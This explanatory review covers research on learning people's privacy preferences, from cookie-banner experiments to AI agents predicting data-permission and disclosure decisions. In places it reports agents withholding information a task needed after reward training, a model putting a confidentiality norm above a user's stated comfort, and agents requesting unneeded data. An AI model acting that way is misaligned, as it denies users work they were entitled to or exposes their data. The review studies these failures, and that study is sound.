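- v is the value of accepting all cookies rather than rejecting them.
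- s is the value of choosing categories of cookie, minus the bother of choosing.
- m is the cost of opening the settings menu.
- ρ is the probability, in the person's mind, that closing the banner means accepting. It is 1 or 0 for people who gave a firm answer. The estimates are 0.35 for those who were unsure and 0.47 for those who didn't answer.
- k is the appeal of closing the banner in itself. On day t of the study it is 0.75 − 1.67/t, so it starts out negative and is positive by the third day.

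Two more terms represent the visual effects. Putting an option first adds δ times the square of its value, and greying it out adds a similar term with a negative coefficient. Because the value is squared, putting an option first makes it more attractive even if its value is negative.

| Option | Neutral banner | "Reject all" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all | v | v + δv² |
| Reject all | 0 | −m |
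| Choose categories | s + δs² − m | s − m |
| Close | ρv + k | ρv + k |

The model sorts people into three types, each with its own values. A person's education and the number of sites they have recently visited affect their probability of belonging to each type.

| | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Accepting all (v) | 2.66 | −4.96 | 1.21 |
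| Choosing categories (s) | 0.41 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Opening the menu (m) | 2.90 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| First place (δ) | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The model predicts that on the third day, a discerner who thinks closing the banner means rejecting will accept on the neutral banner 57% of the time, reject 17%, close it 20% and choose categories 6%. If "Reject all" moves into the menu, acceptance rises to 68% and rejection falls to 3%, even though the user's values are the same. An agent that fitted a plain logit model to choices on the second banner would conclude that this user minds tracking much less than they do.

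However, the model can't distinguish someone who finds the menu's extra click a nuisance from someone who doesn't realize that the menu contains "Reject all". Both would appear to have a high m.

### From choices to welfare

Farronato and colleagues distinguish *decision utility*, which determines what a person chooses, from *welfare utility*, which measures how good the result is for them. To get welfare utility from decision utility, they remove the visual terms and replace the person's belief about what clicking the X does with the site's actual default. They keep m, the term for lost time, because they think losing time makes the person worse off.

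Suppose a rejector thinks that closing a banner rejects cookies. On the third day, the model predicts that they close 53% of neutral banners. If closing does reject cookies, the standard logit formula puts the value of facing the banner at 0.82. If closing accepts them, the rejector loses 4.96 each time they close, and the value falls to 0.82 − 0.53 × 4.96, or about −1.8. The choices are identical in both cases, so an agent couldn't infer this loss from any choice record without information about the mistaken belief.

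The researchers used time to put a dollar value on privacy and on avoiding extra clicks, because the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for either. Opening the menu took an extra 4.07 seconds. At $42 an hour, that time is worth just under 5 cents a site, or about $2.50 a week for someone who visits 53 different sites. Setting m equal to the per-site amount converts the other values to dollars. For an acceptor with that wage, accepting cookies is worth a little over 4 cents a site.

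Requiring an extra click works like adding a fee of known size to a permission request, except that the click's monetary equivalent is unknown. Farronato and colleagues derive hourly wages from household income, which overstates them for households with two earners. They also leave out annoyance, which would make an extra click a greater burden than the lost time alone.

Here are the resulting values in dollars per user per week. Only the differences between rows are meaningful.

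| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects (the EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and users know that closing accepts | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

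Farronato and colleagues rate the neutral banner with an accepting default as the best design. But it is worth only 7 cents a week more than the European norm, they give no margin of error for that difference, and it leaves rejectors $1.03 worse off. The case for making "Reject all" visible is stronger, because either neutral design is worth about 60 cents a week more than the common American one.

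Letting people choose once in the browser adds another $3.74 compared with showing them the best banner when they have correct beliefs. Almost all of this gain is time saved, because people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing. Even discerners, who would like to treat sites differently, gain more from the saved time than they lose by applying one rule everywhere.

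The estimated saving is probably too high for American users today, because it assumes that every new site shows a banner. But browser-level choice would still rank first unless people dealt with each banner in under 0.64 seconds or valued their time at less than $3.10 an hour. When asked directly, 62.4% of participants preferred a tool that answered all banners for them, and 13.4% preferred answering each one themselves.

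Farronato and colleagues are also reassured that participants said they would pay $4 on average for such a tool, which is close to the estimated gain. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the gain is per week, whereas the survey question didn't say whether the price was for a week or for permanent use.

### Does the neutral banner show what people want?

All these values assume that people's choices on the neutral banner reflect their welfare, provided they know what closing it does. The revised *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't avoid normative assumptions of this kind.

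The neutral banner puts every choice except picking categories one click away, and reversing the order of "Accept all" and "Reject all" hardly changes the results. But even a banner that treats the options equally can leave people with false beliefs about them. The welfare calculation corrects for false beliefs about closing a banner, but not about rejecting cookies.

Ginger Jin, an economist at the University of Maryland, discussed *Designing Consent* at a US Federal Trade Commission conference and asked whether acceptance rates of 61–65% were too high, given how worried people say they are about privacy (Jin, 2026). People might accept only because they fear losing convenience if they reject. If a user accepts because they wrongly think the site will otherwise stop working, v includes the imagined loss. The model would then count their acceptance as a gain when they might be better off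 rejecting.

The participants' explanations are consistent with this. When asked why they had accepted all cookies on some occasion, 38.6% said they trusted the site, 21.9% said it was easier, and 17.6% said they wanted the site to work well. Ease is an odd reason to accept on a neutral banner, where rejecting also takes one click. Some of the people who gave that reason may have been thinking of other banners, or may accept out of habit.

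Jin also asked whether preferences would change if regulators banned manipulative designs, and thought they could shift in either direction. Another concern was that sites might get around a browser-level choice with new pop-ups or *fingerprinting* (recognizing a device from its technical characteristics). These workarounds would reduce both the time saved and the protection for people who reject cookies.

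Lin's revision adds a survey of 320 former participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. Privacy attitudes were similar in all three groups, which makes it less likely that the original sample was unusual. Of the respondents, 95.3% preferred a banner that showed "Reject all" to one that hid it. But they put much lower prices on different designs when asked what they would pay than when asked what they would accept as payment, so the survey doesn't establish how much the designs are worth in dollars.

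### Learning from people who go against the default

*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) offers a method that doesn't require a neutral screen. Suppose a company randomly assigns customers to an opt-out or an opt-in default for data sharing, and 70% share under opt-out and 40% under opt-in.

If nobody would go against the default whichever way it was set, the 40 who share under opt-in would also share under opt-out, and the 30 who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. The remaining 30 follow the default. As with the gift cards, these figures don't show which customers those 30 are.

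Of the 70 consistent customers, 40 (57%) prefer sharing. In the whole population, the share who prefer it is between 40%, if none of the followers do, and 70%, if all of them do.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- **The default doesn't affect what people value.** This fails if customers take it as advice about the risks.
- **The company assigns defaults at random,** or at least independently of what people would choose.
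- **Consistent choices reveal preferences.** Someone who wrongly thinks the company sells data to insurers may refuse under both defaults, and the method would record this as a real preference.
- **Nobody defies the default.** If 10 customers did, only 30 would always share and 20 would always refuse, so 60% of the consistent customers would prefer sharing.

Without the last assumption, the 57% becomes a minimum for the consistent group, and the range for the population widens to between 10% and 100%.

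To narrow the range, we need to know what the followers prefer. They may differ from the rest, since people who care little either way have less reason to change a setting. In the working-paper version, Goldin and Reck (2018) study a firm where 49% of employees joined the pension plan under opt-in and 86% under opt-out. About 78% of the consistent employees preferred to join. If followers want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 71% of them prefer to join. The estimate falls to 56% if followers are instead the people with least at stake, and the data don't show which assumption is right.

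The company could learn more from an experiment that makes the settings easier to change, which shouldn't affect what people want. Suppose sharing then becomes 65% under opt-out and 45% under opt-in. The consistent group has grown from 70 to 80, and the number in it who prefer sharing has grown from 40 to 45, so half of the 10 people who stopped following the default prefer sharing. Goldin and Reck call this kind of change to the settings a *decision quality instrument*.

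The method also applies to cookie banners if we treat which button is hidden as the frame and count any choice other than "Accept all" as not accepting. On assigned sites, people accepted 73% of the time when "Reject all" was hidden and 19% when "Accept all" was hidden. If nobody defied the design, 19% would accept on either banner, 27% would accept on neither, and 54% would go with the design. Among those who would choose the same way on both banners, 41% favour accepting. Among everyone, the share who favour accepting could be anywhere from 19% to 73%. The 65% who accepted on the neutral banner fall within that range, but using 65% as the estimate requires assuming that the neutral banner is accurate.

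Using the order of the buttons as the frame gives a much narrower range. People accepted 67% of the time when "Accept all" came first and 65% when "Reject all" did, a difference of only two points. But reordering the buttons is too weak a change to reveal which people would switch their answer to avoid an extra click, so the narrower range isn't more trustworthy.

### What an agent could copy

An assistant could randomize how it asks for permission, for example by changing the order of the buttons or which one is pre-selected. It would then know that differences in the user's answers between versions come from the screen, not the request. With one user, it could apply Goldin and Reck's calculation to a set of similar requests instead of people. If the user shared in 70% of the requests where "Allow" was pre-selected and 40% of those where "Don't allow" was, they would be following the pre-selected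 button in about 30% of requests. This requires that the requests be similar enough for one answer to make sense for all of them, and that the user not notice the pattern and react to it.

Hiding "Don't allow" would be informative, but it would also be unethical, because it would lead some users to disclose data that they wanted to keep private. An agent could use stronger frames only when it can undo the disclosure, or when it hides "Allow" and the worst outcome is a less useful answer.

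The agent should record dismissed requests separately. It should ask the user at least once what they think happens when they swipe a request away, and preferably tell them what actually happens. It can then interpret later dismissals, and it won't act on a default the user doesn't know about.

The browser-level results suggest that an agent should ask for a general rule early on. Accepting all cookies everywhere would be worth $5.81 a week to the average user and rejecting them $4.98, so an agent that knew nothing about a new user and went by the average would accept. A user who prefers to reject would then lose $4.66 a week compared with their preferred rule. If the agent asked each user to pick a rule, the average would rise to $6.63. The question takes a few seconds and is worth about 82 cents a week on average, with most of the gain going to the minority who would have lost out.

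## Predicting data permissions for AI agents from a few decisions

One rule can cover all cookies, but an assistant may handle anything from film preferences to passport numbers. It has to learn the user's privacy preferences for many kinds of request from only a few answers to each.

In the first lunch example, even ten answers were too few to tell whether the user preferred to share. For a user who shares 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39), the standard error of the estimated log-odds, or the typical size of the estimation error, is about 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2) after n answers. It is 1.25 after 4 answers and 0.25 after 100. The formula understates the error for four answers, because there is a 41% chance that all four are "yes", which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

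### Borrowing from other users

An agent can reduce this error by starting from what other people chose, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Suppose others share 70% of the time, and the agent gives that rate as much weight as ten of the user's own answers. If the user says yes three times and no once, the agent estimates their sharing rate at (7 + 3) / (10 + 4), or 71%.

For the user who shares 80% of the time, an estimate from four answers alone is typically off by 20 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by about 9. But for a user who shares only 10% of the time, pooling increases the typical error from 15 points to 43, because the estimate starts at 70% and four answers don't lower it enough. Pooling only with users who have answered similarly should help, if such users exist and the agent can recognize them.

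### Training an imaginary assistant

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent interruptions and automatic review by another AI, with little transparency or control. One of the proposed systems, described by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, instead predicts each user's permission decisions from their earlier ones.

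The researchers recruited 205 Americans online, later excluding two, and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. The study used 65 scenarios written by the researchers, which covered eight domains, such as travel and finance, and involved 21 tools. Each participant decided on permissions for 20 scenarios, most of which involved several kinds of data. For each kind, they chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

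Wu and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand because they wanted them to be as careful as they would be with a real assistant. Every permission question also warned that the agent might collect data it didn't need. Participants' answers may therefore be more guarded than their everyday permission choices.

On average, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%, so they wanted the agent to ask again in more than half of cases. They chose "always share" most often for entertainment (55.6%) and least often for finance (22.2%).

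In five of the 20 scenarios, the agent also requested data that the task didn't require. Wu and colleagues call sharing such data *over-permissioning* and withholding necessary data *under-permissioning*. Over-permissioning was much more common. Nine in ten participants over-permissioned at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and nobody gave the appropriate answer every time. Participants shared their workspace name unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, but withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it.

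Withholding necessary data isn't always a mistake, because "appropriate" here means what the task needs, not what the user values. Someone may prefer to do their own taxes rather than give an agent their social security number. Over-permissioning is more worrying. Participants shared a piece of data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, compared with 38% when they correctly saw that it didn't. Many unnecessary disclosures therefore seem to result from a false belief about the task.

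### Two predictors in one

The predictor combines two methods. One is *collaborative filtering*, which shops use to recommend products. It predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with similar past answers. Wu and colleagues used a version that gives every user and every request a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each user's list with the lists of the requests they have answered, and each request's list with the lists of the users who answered it, so users who answer alike end up with similar lists.

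To score a new request, the method multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the request and adds the results. Suppose a user's numbers are (2, −1), a request for listening history has (1, 0), and a request for bank details has (0, 1). The requests score 2 and −1. With a threshold of 0, the method predicts that the user will share the listening history and withhold the bank details.

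Collaborative filtering can't score a kind of data that nobody in the records has been asked about. A language model can, because it knows roughly what a driving licence number is and who might misuse it. The combined predictor works as follows:

1. Collaborative filtering predicts the user's answers to requests they haven't seen.
2. The system keeps the predictions that it is confident about, which cover 35% of requests, and writes them out as examples, such as "Tax Management; SSN; Deny".
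3. It gives these to a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini), along with the user's own past decisions, their age group, education and gender, and their attitudes to AI and privacy.
4. The model predicts "allow" or "deny" for the new request and states how confident it is.

When Wu and colleagues passed on all the predictions from collaborative filtering instead of just the confident ones, accuracy fell.

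### What the accuracy figures cover

For the test, they kept only the "always" and "never" answers from the 181 people who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were to share. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the scenarios and predicted the hidden answers from the rest. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Share of requests it was confident about |
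|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | – | – |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model with the user's history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Combining the methods helps only slightly, and on the confident cases, collaborative filtering alone was more accurate and covered slightly more requests. The 94.4% accuracy applies only to confident predictions, and the user must still decide the other 74.1% of requests. An assistant that used only these predictions would spare the user about a quarter of the questions, in a set that already excludes every "ask me next time" answer.

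Without any past decisions, the combined predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than always allowing. Decisions from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%, and the full history of four to 16 scenarios raised it to 85.1%. Participants made an average of 42 permanent decisions across at most 20 scenarios, or more than two per scenario, so the early gain may require more than four decisions.

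*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the same data to study new users. It gave the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro a person's experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, but no past decisions. The model picked the right one of the four answers 42.7% of the time, while predicting the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time. A stronger model may not close this gap, since larger models and more reasoning made little difference across five datasets.

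In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) kept the "ask me" answers and predicted whether a new user would choose "always share" or anything else. Given one case of each kind, their method would rank the pair correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's reports about themselves are therefore a poor substitute for even a few of their decisions.

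### Deciding by precedent

An agent can check whether one of the user's own decisions settles a new request, instead of looking for similar users. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ARIEL. In the paper's example, a user has agreed to share their full social security number with a bank to open an account. If the bank asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, the earlier "yes" should cover it. But permission to share part of the number doesn't imply permission to share all of it.

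ARIEL represents each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity. Before any new request arrives, a language model uses the user's past answers and general knowledge to rank the possible values of every parameter except the data subject. It ranks data types by sensitivity, for example, and recipients by how much the user trusts them. If the user approved sharing something with their parents but not with their friends, parents rank as more trusted. When a request arrives, ARIEL then:

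1. finds past requests that differ from the new one in at most one parameter
2. uses the language model to place the two differing values in the ranking
3. counts a past "yes" in favour of sharing if the new value is no riskier, and a past "no" against sharing if the new value is at least as risky
4. follows the majority, or asks the user if there is a tie or no past decision applies.

ARIEL assumes that moving up a ranking never increases the privacy reward for sharing if everything else stays the same, and that the user's past answers usually matched the sign of that reward. These assumptions let it extend a decision to a new case without estimating the size of the reward.

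The assumption about rankings can fail when no single ranking of data types fits a person. Flemings and colleagues note that someone might consider their income more sensitive than their social security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive when dealing with a friend.

ARIEL was tested on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants (500 people) and one about student data (302 people). For each person, it used 60 answers to predict ten others. The surveys asked whether a data flow was acceptable, and the second concerned data about "a student", so the answers may reflect people's views of social norms as much as what they want for themselves.

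These results are for GPT-5 on the student data. The F1 score combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of the person's approvals that the system found.

| Method | F1 score for approvals | Requests decided, out of 3,020 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, must answer | 74.0% | 3,020 |
| Language model, may abstain | 74.4% | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 84.8% | 1,603 |
| Language model, only on the requests that ARIEL decided | 82.0% | 1,603 |

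Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL reduces the error, measured as the gap to a perfect score, by 40.6%, from 25.6 points to 15.2. But ARIEL left almost half the requests undecided. The ordinary language model scored 82.0% on the requests ARIEL did decide, so most of the improvement comes from leaving some requests undecided. Across both surveys and the three large models tested, ARIEL's advantage on the requests it decided ranged from 0.1 to 5.4 points.

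ARIEL's ability to abstain is still useful. The language model scored only 65.3% on the requests that ARIEL left undecided, yet it abstained just 2% of the time when allowed to. ARIEL can also show the past decisions behind each answer, which lets the user correct it. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) pursues the same goal by condensing past answers into a short, readable profile, which predicted up to 87% of decisions in the smart-home survey.

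Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Half came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as a housemate had appeared only once or twice. Another five came from users who seemed to contradict themselves. One user refused to share bank details for making transactions but accepted sharing them for no stated purpose. ARIEL can't distinguish a user's mistake from a difference that the user saw and the ranking missed.

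### Copying mistakes and majorities

All these tests score a prediction as correct if it matches the person's answer. Suppose a user shares their workspace name because they wrongly think a task needs it. A predictor that learns this habit will approve the next unnecessary request and be scored as correct. Wu and colleagues also seem to have tested their predictor only on data that the tasks needed. If so, its accuracy doesn't show how well it would stop an agent that asks for data it doesn't need.

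Real permission records may contain more mistakes than survey answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from such a record would ask less often and approve more, so the user would have fewer chances to correct it.

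Accuracy also varied widely between users. Wu and colleagues found that the predictor was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best, and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It did no better than chance (49%) for one user, who was happy to share data about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, finance or social life.

Some of these errors came from other people's answers, which collaborative filtering used to supply examples. Among the worst-predicted users, 10.5% of these examples were wrong, compared with 0.5% among the best-predicted. The language model tended to follow the examples even when they were wrong. The worst-predicted users also had shorter histories, so the predictor had less evidence of their own preferences to weigh against the majority's answers.

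### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly sharing data and needlessly withholding it. Suppose sharing is worth +1 if the user would welcome it and −L if they would resent it, and withholding is worth 0. If p is the probability that they would welcome it, sharing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)L. The agent should share only if p is greater than L / (1 + L).

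If L is the loss from a mistake, the threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and about 94% when L is 15. So if the agent is 80% sure that the user would welcome sharing, it should share their calendar if L is 3 (0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2), but not their passport if L is 15 (0.8 − 3 = −2.2).

The same reasoning changes how the predictors compare. This table shows the average loss per request for three values of L, based on the error rates that Wu and colleagues report. A needless refusal always counts as a loss of 1.

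| Policy | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 0.31 | 0.92 | 4.60 |
| Never share | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Predictor without history | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Predictor with full history | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The predictor without history is slightly worse than always sharing if a wrongful disclosure and a needless refusal are equally bad, but much better if a wrongful disclosure is three times as bad. Once a wrongful disclosure is more than about 13 times as bad, never sharing is better than even the predictor with 85.1% accuracy. A stricter threshold would help the predictor but lead to more refusals.

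Some of its apparent failures might then be sensible. For payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time, largely because it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. That caution is justified if leaking a card number is harmful enough.

The agent can also hand the decision back to the user if the answer is worth the interruption. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that labels photos as private or public. It considers how bad each kind of error is for the particular user, and leaves the photos it is unsure about for the user to label. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest setting different confidence thresholds for different users and domains.

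The agent needs to know L to set these thresholds. It can't learn L from a record of "always" and "never" answers, because a refusal doesn't show how much the user would mind the data being shared. The agent could ask how bad a mistake would be, or offer choices between different amounts of detail, which reveal more than a yes or no.

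## How much detail users let a message disclose

An agent that writes messages for its user can usually disclose only part of the information, for example by leaving out a name or writing "a health problem" instead of the diagnosis. A user who refuses one wording may accept another. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 169 people, who rated nine versions of a message in each of about ten scenarios.

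All 60 scenarios involve sharing that breaks a privacy norm. In one, someone tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a woman who has survived violence from her partner. A language model wrote the nine versions, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. The least revealing mentions only that "a friend of mine" is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing names Emily and describes where she jogs each morning and which support meeting she attended.

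Participants said whether they would feel comfortable with each version, giving 14,850 yes-or-no ratings. The study randomly assigned each person one role for all their scenarios, with 63 as senders, 64 as recipients, and 42 as the person the message was about. About half of the participants read that the sender's AI assistant was doing the sharing.

### From a hidden preference to a boundary

Guo and colleagues describe the answers with the formula

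y = f(p, c)

Here p is the user's privacy preference, which nobody can observe, and c is the context, including the user's role and whether an AI is involved. The result, y, is a list of nine values, each 1 or 0, that they call a *disclosure boundary*. They don't specify f. The simplest reading is that y has a 1 for every version whose privacy reward reaches the level at which the user feels comfortable.

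An assistant learns more from a user's boundary, meaning how much detail they let a message disclose, than from a single answer. Suppose two users refuse to let an assistant send the most revealing version of a message. One would accept all the details if the message left out Emily's name, and the other would accept the name but not the details. The assistant can't tell these users apart from their refusals alone, but knowing each user's boundary would show it what it could send instead.

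The grid also allows some comparison of how much a user minds detail and identifiability. Suppose a user accepts the full details in an anonymous message but rejects the vaguest message that hints at who the friend is. If the penalties for detail and identifiability simply add up, this user minds one step towards identifying Emily more than two steps of detail.

Nine yes-or-no answers can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, but only 20 are possible if more detail or more identifying information never makes a message more acceptable. Under that condition, the number of levels of detail the user accepts, from zero to three, can only stay the same or fall as the message goes from anonymous to partly identifiable to naming the person.

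An agent could then find the whole boundary with at most five questions, if the user made no mistakes. It would start by asking about the most detailed anonymous version. If the user said yes, it would ask about the same detail with more identifying information. If the user said no, it would ask about less detail. Each answer settles a whole row or column of the grid.

### When more detail is better

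Real users may depart from the 20 patterns because they misread one of nine similar messages, or because detail can be useful. In another scenario, someone tells the whole office that a coworker has coeliac disease. Saying only that a colleague has "a dietary need" protects nobody, but explaining the strict gluten-free diet might, so a user could sensibly reject the vague message and accept the detailed one.

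In CIDER, acceptance never rose with detail in 81.27% of boundaries, and never rose with identifiability in 79.09%. Between 60% and 79% of boundaries must therefore fit one of the 20 patterns in which acceptance rises with neither, compared with 4% if people had tossed a coin for each answer. Random mistakes could explain the exceptions. If people made mistakes on between 3.5% and 7% of their answers, depending on where their boundaries lay, about a fifth of boundaries would break the rule along each dimension. Participants rated each version only once, so the data can't separate mistakes from a real preference for detail. An agent could tell them apart by asking again, because only a real preference would stay the same between rounds.

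There is better evidence that identifying information can have value. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to analyse the same survey, found that acceptance generally fell as messages became more identifiable, but not when people imagined sharing their own information without an AI. The anonymous versions of these messages presented the sender's own news as someone else's, so a message about the sender's work on Wikipedia referred to "some Wikipedia editors". Many people may find it more natural, or more honest, to write "I".

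### What people accepted

Across all scenarios and roles, participants accepted these shares of each version:

| | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Names the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Naming the person in a general message lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points, while adding full detail to an anonymous message lowered it by 18. The survey may exaggerate how consistently people react to detail and identifying information, because it told participants to judge only those two features and highlighted both in the text.

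Every user changed their boundary between at least two scenarios. On average, one user's answers in two scenarios matched on 64% of the versions, and two users' answers in the same scenario matched on 59%. About 54% would match if answers depended only on the acceptance rates in the table. Knowing the user therefore helps predict their answers somewhat more than knowing the scenario does, but neither helps much on its own.

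### Predicting a new boundary

Guo and colleagues gave 12 language models a user's answers from up to six scenarios and asked them to predict the nine answers in another. In one version of the test, the models saw the full text of the past scenarios and messages. In another, the same models saw only the answers, labelled with each version's level of detail and identifiability. This table shows the accuracy of seven models:

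| Model | No history | Six scenarios, labels only | Six scenarios, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87% | 68.69% | 72.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57% | 69.41% | 71.98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70% | 66.18% | 68.29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.85% | 67.04% | 68.10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.79% | 65.26% | 63.19% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.23% | 62.69% | 61.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.34% | 58.50% | 57.77% |

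With the full text, history raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 11.41 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. But without history, no model clearly beat a fixed rule that predicts "yes" for the five versions that most people accept and "no" for the other four, which would be right about 62% of the time. GPT-5.4 with a full history beat that rule by about ten points.

The larger models could use the text to work out how the user's view depended on the situation. The smallest models did better without the text, which suggests that they mainly copied the user's general tolerance for names and details. This makes privacy harder to protect, because a small model can run on the user's own device, while using a large one usually means sending the user's history to a company.

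One past scenario raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 65.37%, and four raised it to 71.07%. The fifth and sixth added little. Six scenarios require 54 answers, which is a lot to ask of a new user, although the five-question method would reduce this to 30 at most. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both date from early 2026, so these results don't show what newer models can do.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although history increased one and reduced the other. For the most revealing version, GPT-5.4 with history wrongly predicted that 10% of unwilling users would accept, up from 2%, and that 55% of willing users would refuse, down from 91%. At the average acceptance rate, that is about 57 more wrongful disclosures and 105 fewer needless refusals in 1,000 cases. If a wrongful disclosure is at least twice as bad as a needless refusal, an agent would do better on this version without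 the history.

Qwen3.5-9B changed in the opposite direction, making fewer wrongful disclosures and more needless refusals. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both kinds of error for all nine versions.

Some models also gave norms more weight than the user's own preferences. In one case, a user was comfortable with all nine versions of a message in which a coach told a close friend about an athlete's knee injury. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would reject all of them because a coach has a professional duty of confidentiality.

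### What ratings of imagined messages can show

Participants only imagined being the subject of a message, so they didn't have to face a friend who had received it. The survey also presented the sharing as already decided, so a "yes" may mean only that the participant would tolerate the wording if something had to be sent. It doesn't show that the participant would rather send the message than send nothing, and an agent has to compare those two options.

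By a rough count from the 2025 paper, participants judged messages about someone else more than 60% of the time. These ratings are still relevant when the participant is the sender, because a user's assistant will sometimes write about the user's friends, and the user may care how it treats them. A recipient's rating is less relevant to the assistant's decisions, because someone who is happy to hear gossip about a colleague may not want their assistant to pass it on.

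The ratings are therefore better evidence of which message features matter to people than of how often a given user would share. An agent could use them to decide which alternatives to offer first, such as a version without the name before one with fewer details, and then learn from the version the user sends.

### When an AI assistant does the sharing

Users may not want an assistant to share what they would share themselves. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* reports that delegation to an AI had no significant effect on acceptance overall, but made people more averse to identifying information. In the fitted model, naming the participants reduced the odds of acceptance by about 70% when their AI assistant did the sharing, but made no clear difference when they imagined writing about themselves.

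An agent that learned only from messages its user wrote by hand would be too willing to name them. In the theory of contextual integrity, the agent is a different sender from the user, so its messages belong to a different context.

The survey asked about an assistant that "automatically shared" the information, so participants may have objected to losing the chance to check the message rather than to the AI itself. If so, they might accept the same wording in a draft they could review. An agent could test this by comparing users' responses to automatic messages and drafts.

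Delegation also reduced agreement between people. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients. Other people's answers therefore predict what a user wants less well when an assistant acts for that user.

### Rewards averaged over many people

Tamber and colleagues nevertheless trained agents on pooled judgements. Their dataset, PrivacyAlign, has 1,350 scenarios in which an agent writes an email, post or other message after reading files and stored memories that contain both useful and sensitive facts. The 599 annotators compared pairs of responses. They marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the one they preferred, and explained why.

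Tamber and colleagues turned these annotations into a reward in two ways. In one, the agent writes four drafts, and a language model judge compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2. The judge first reads what the annotators wrote about two earlier responses to the same task. A draft's reward is its average margin over the other three, and training makes the drafts with above-average rewards more likely.

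The other method trains a separate reward model to predict the annotators' average preference and the share of them who saw a leak. This model then scores new drafts without any annotations.

These are the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Agent | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
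| Trained with the reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Trained with the judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Both methods halved the leaks, but the reward model did so partly by making the agent withhold more of the information the task needed. It had learned from the annotators' marks for leaks but not for omissions. The judge that read the annotations avoided this problem. However, the models that scored the final results also read annotations, so the test resembled training with that judge.

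An agent trained in this way learns what people on average consider appropriate, which can be wrong for every individual. Suppose two users each need an assistant to tell colleagues that they will miss a meeting. One wants to give no reason, and the other wants everyone to know about their cancer treatment so that people stop asking. Both would dislike a message that only mentions "a medical appointment", because it invites questions.

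| Message | Reward for the guarded user | Reward for the open user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| "A medical appointment" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cancer treatment | −4 | +2 | −1 |

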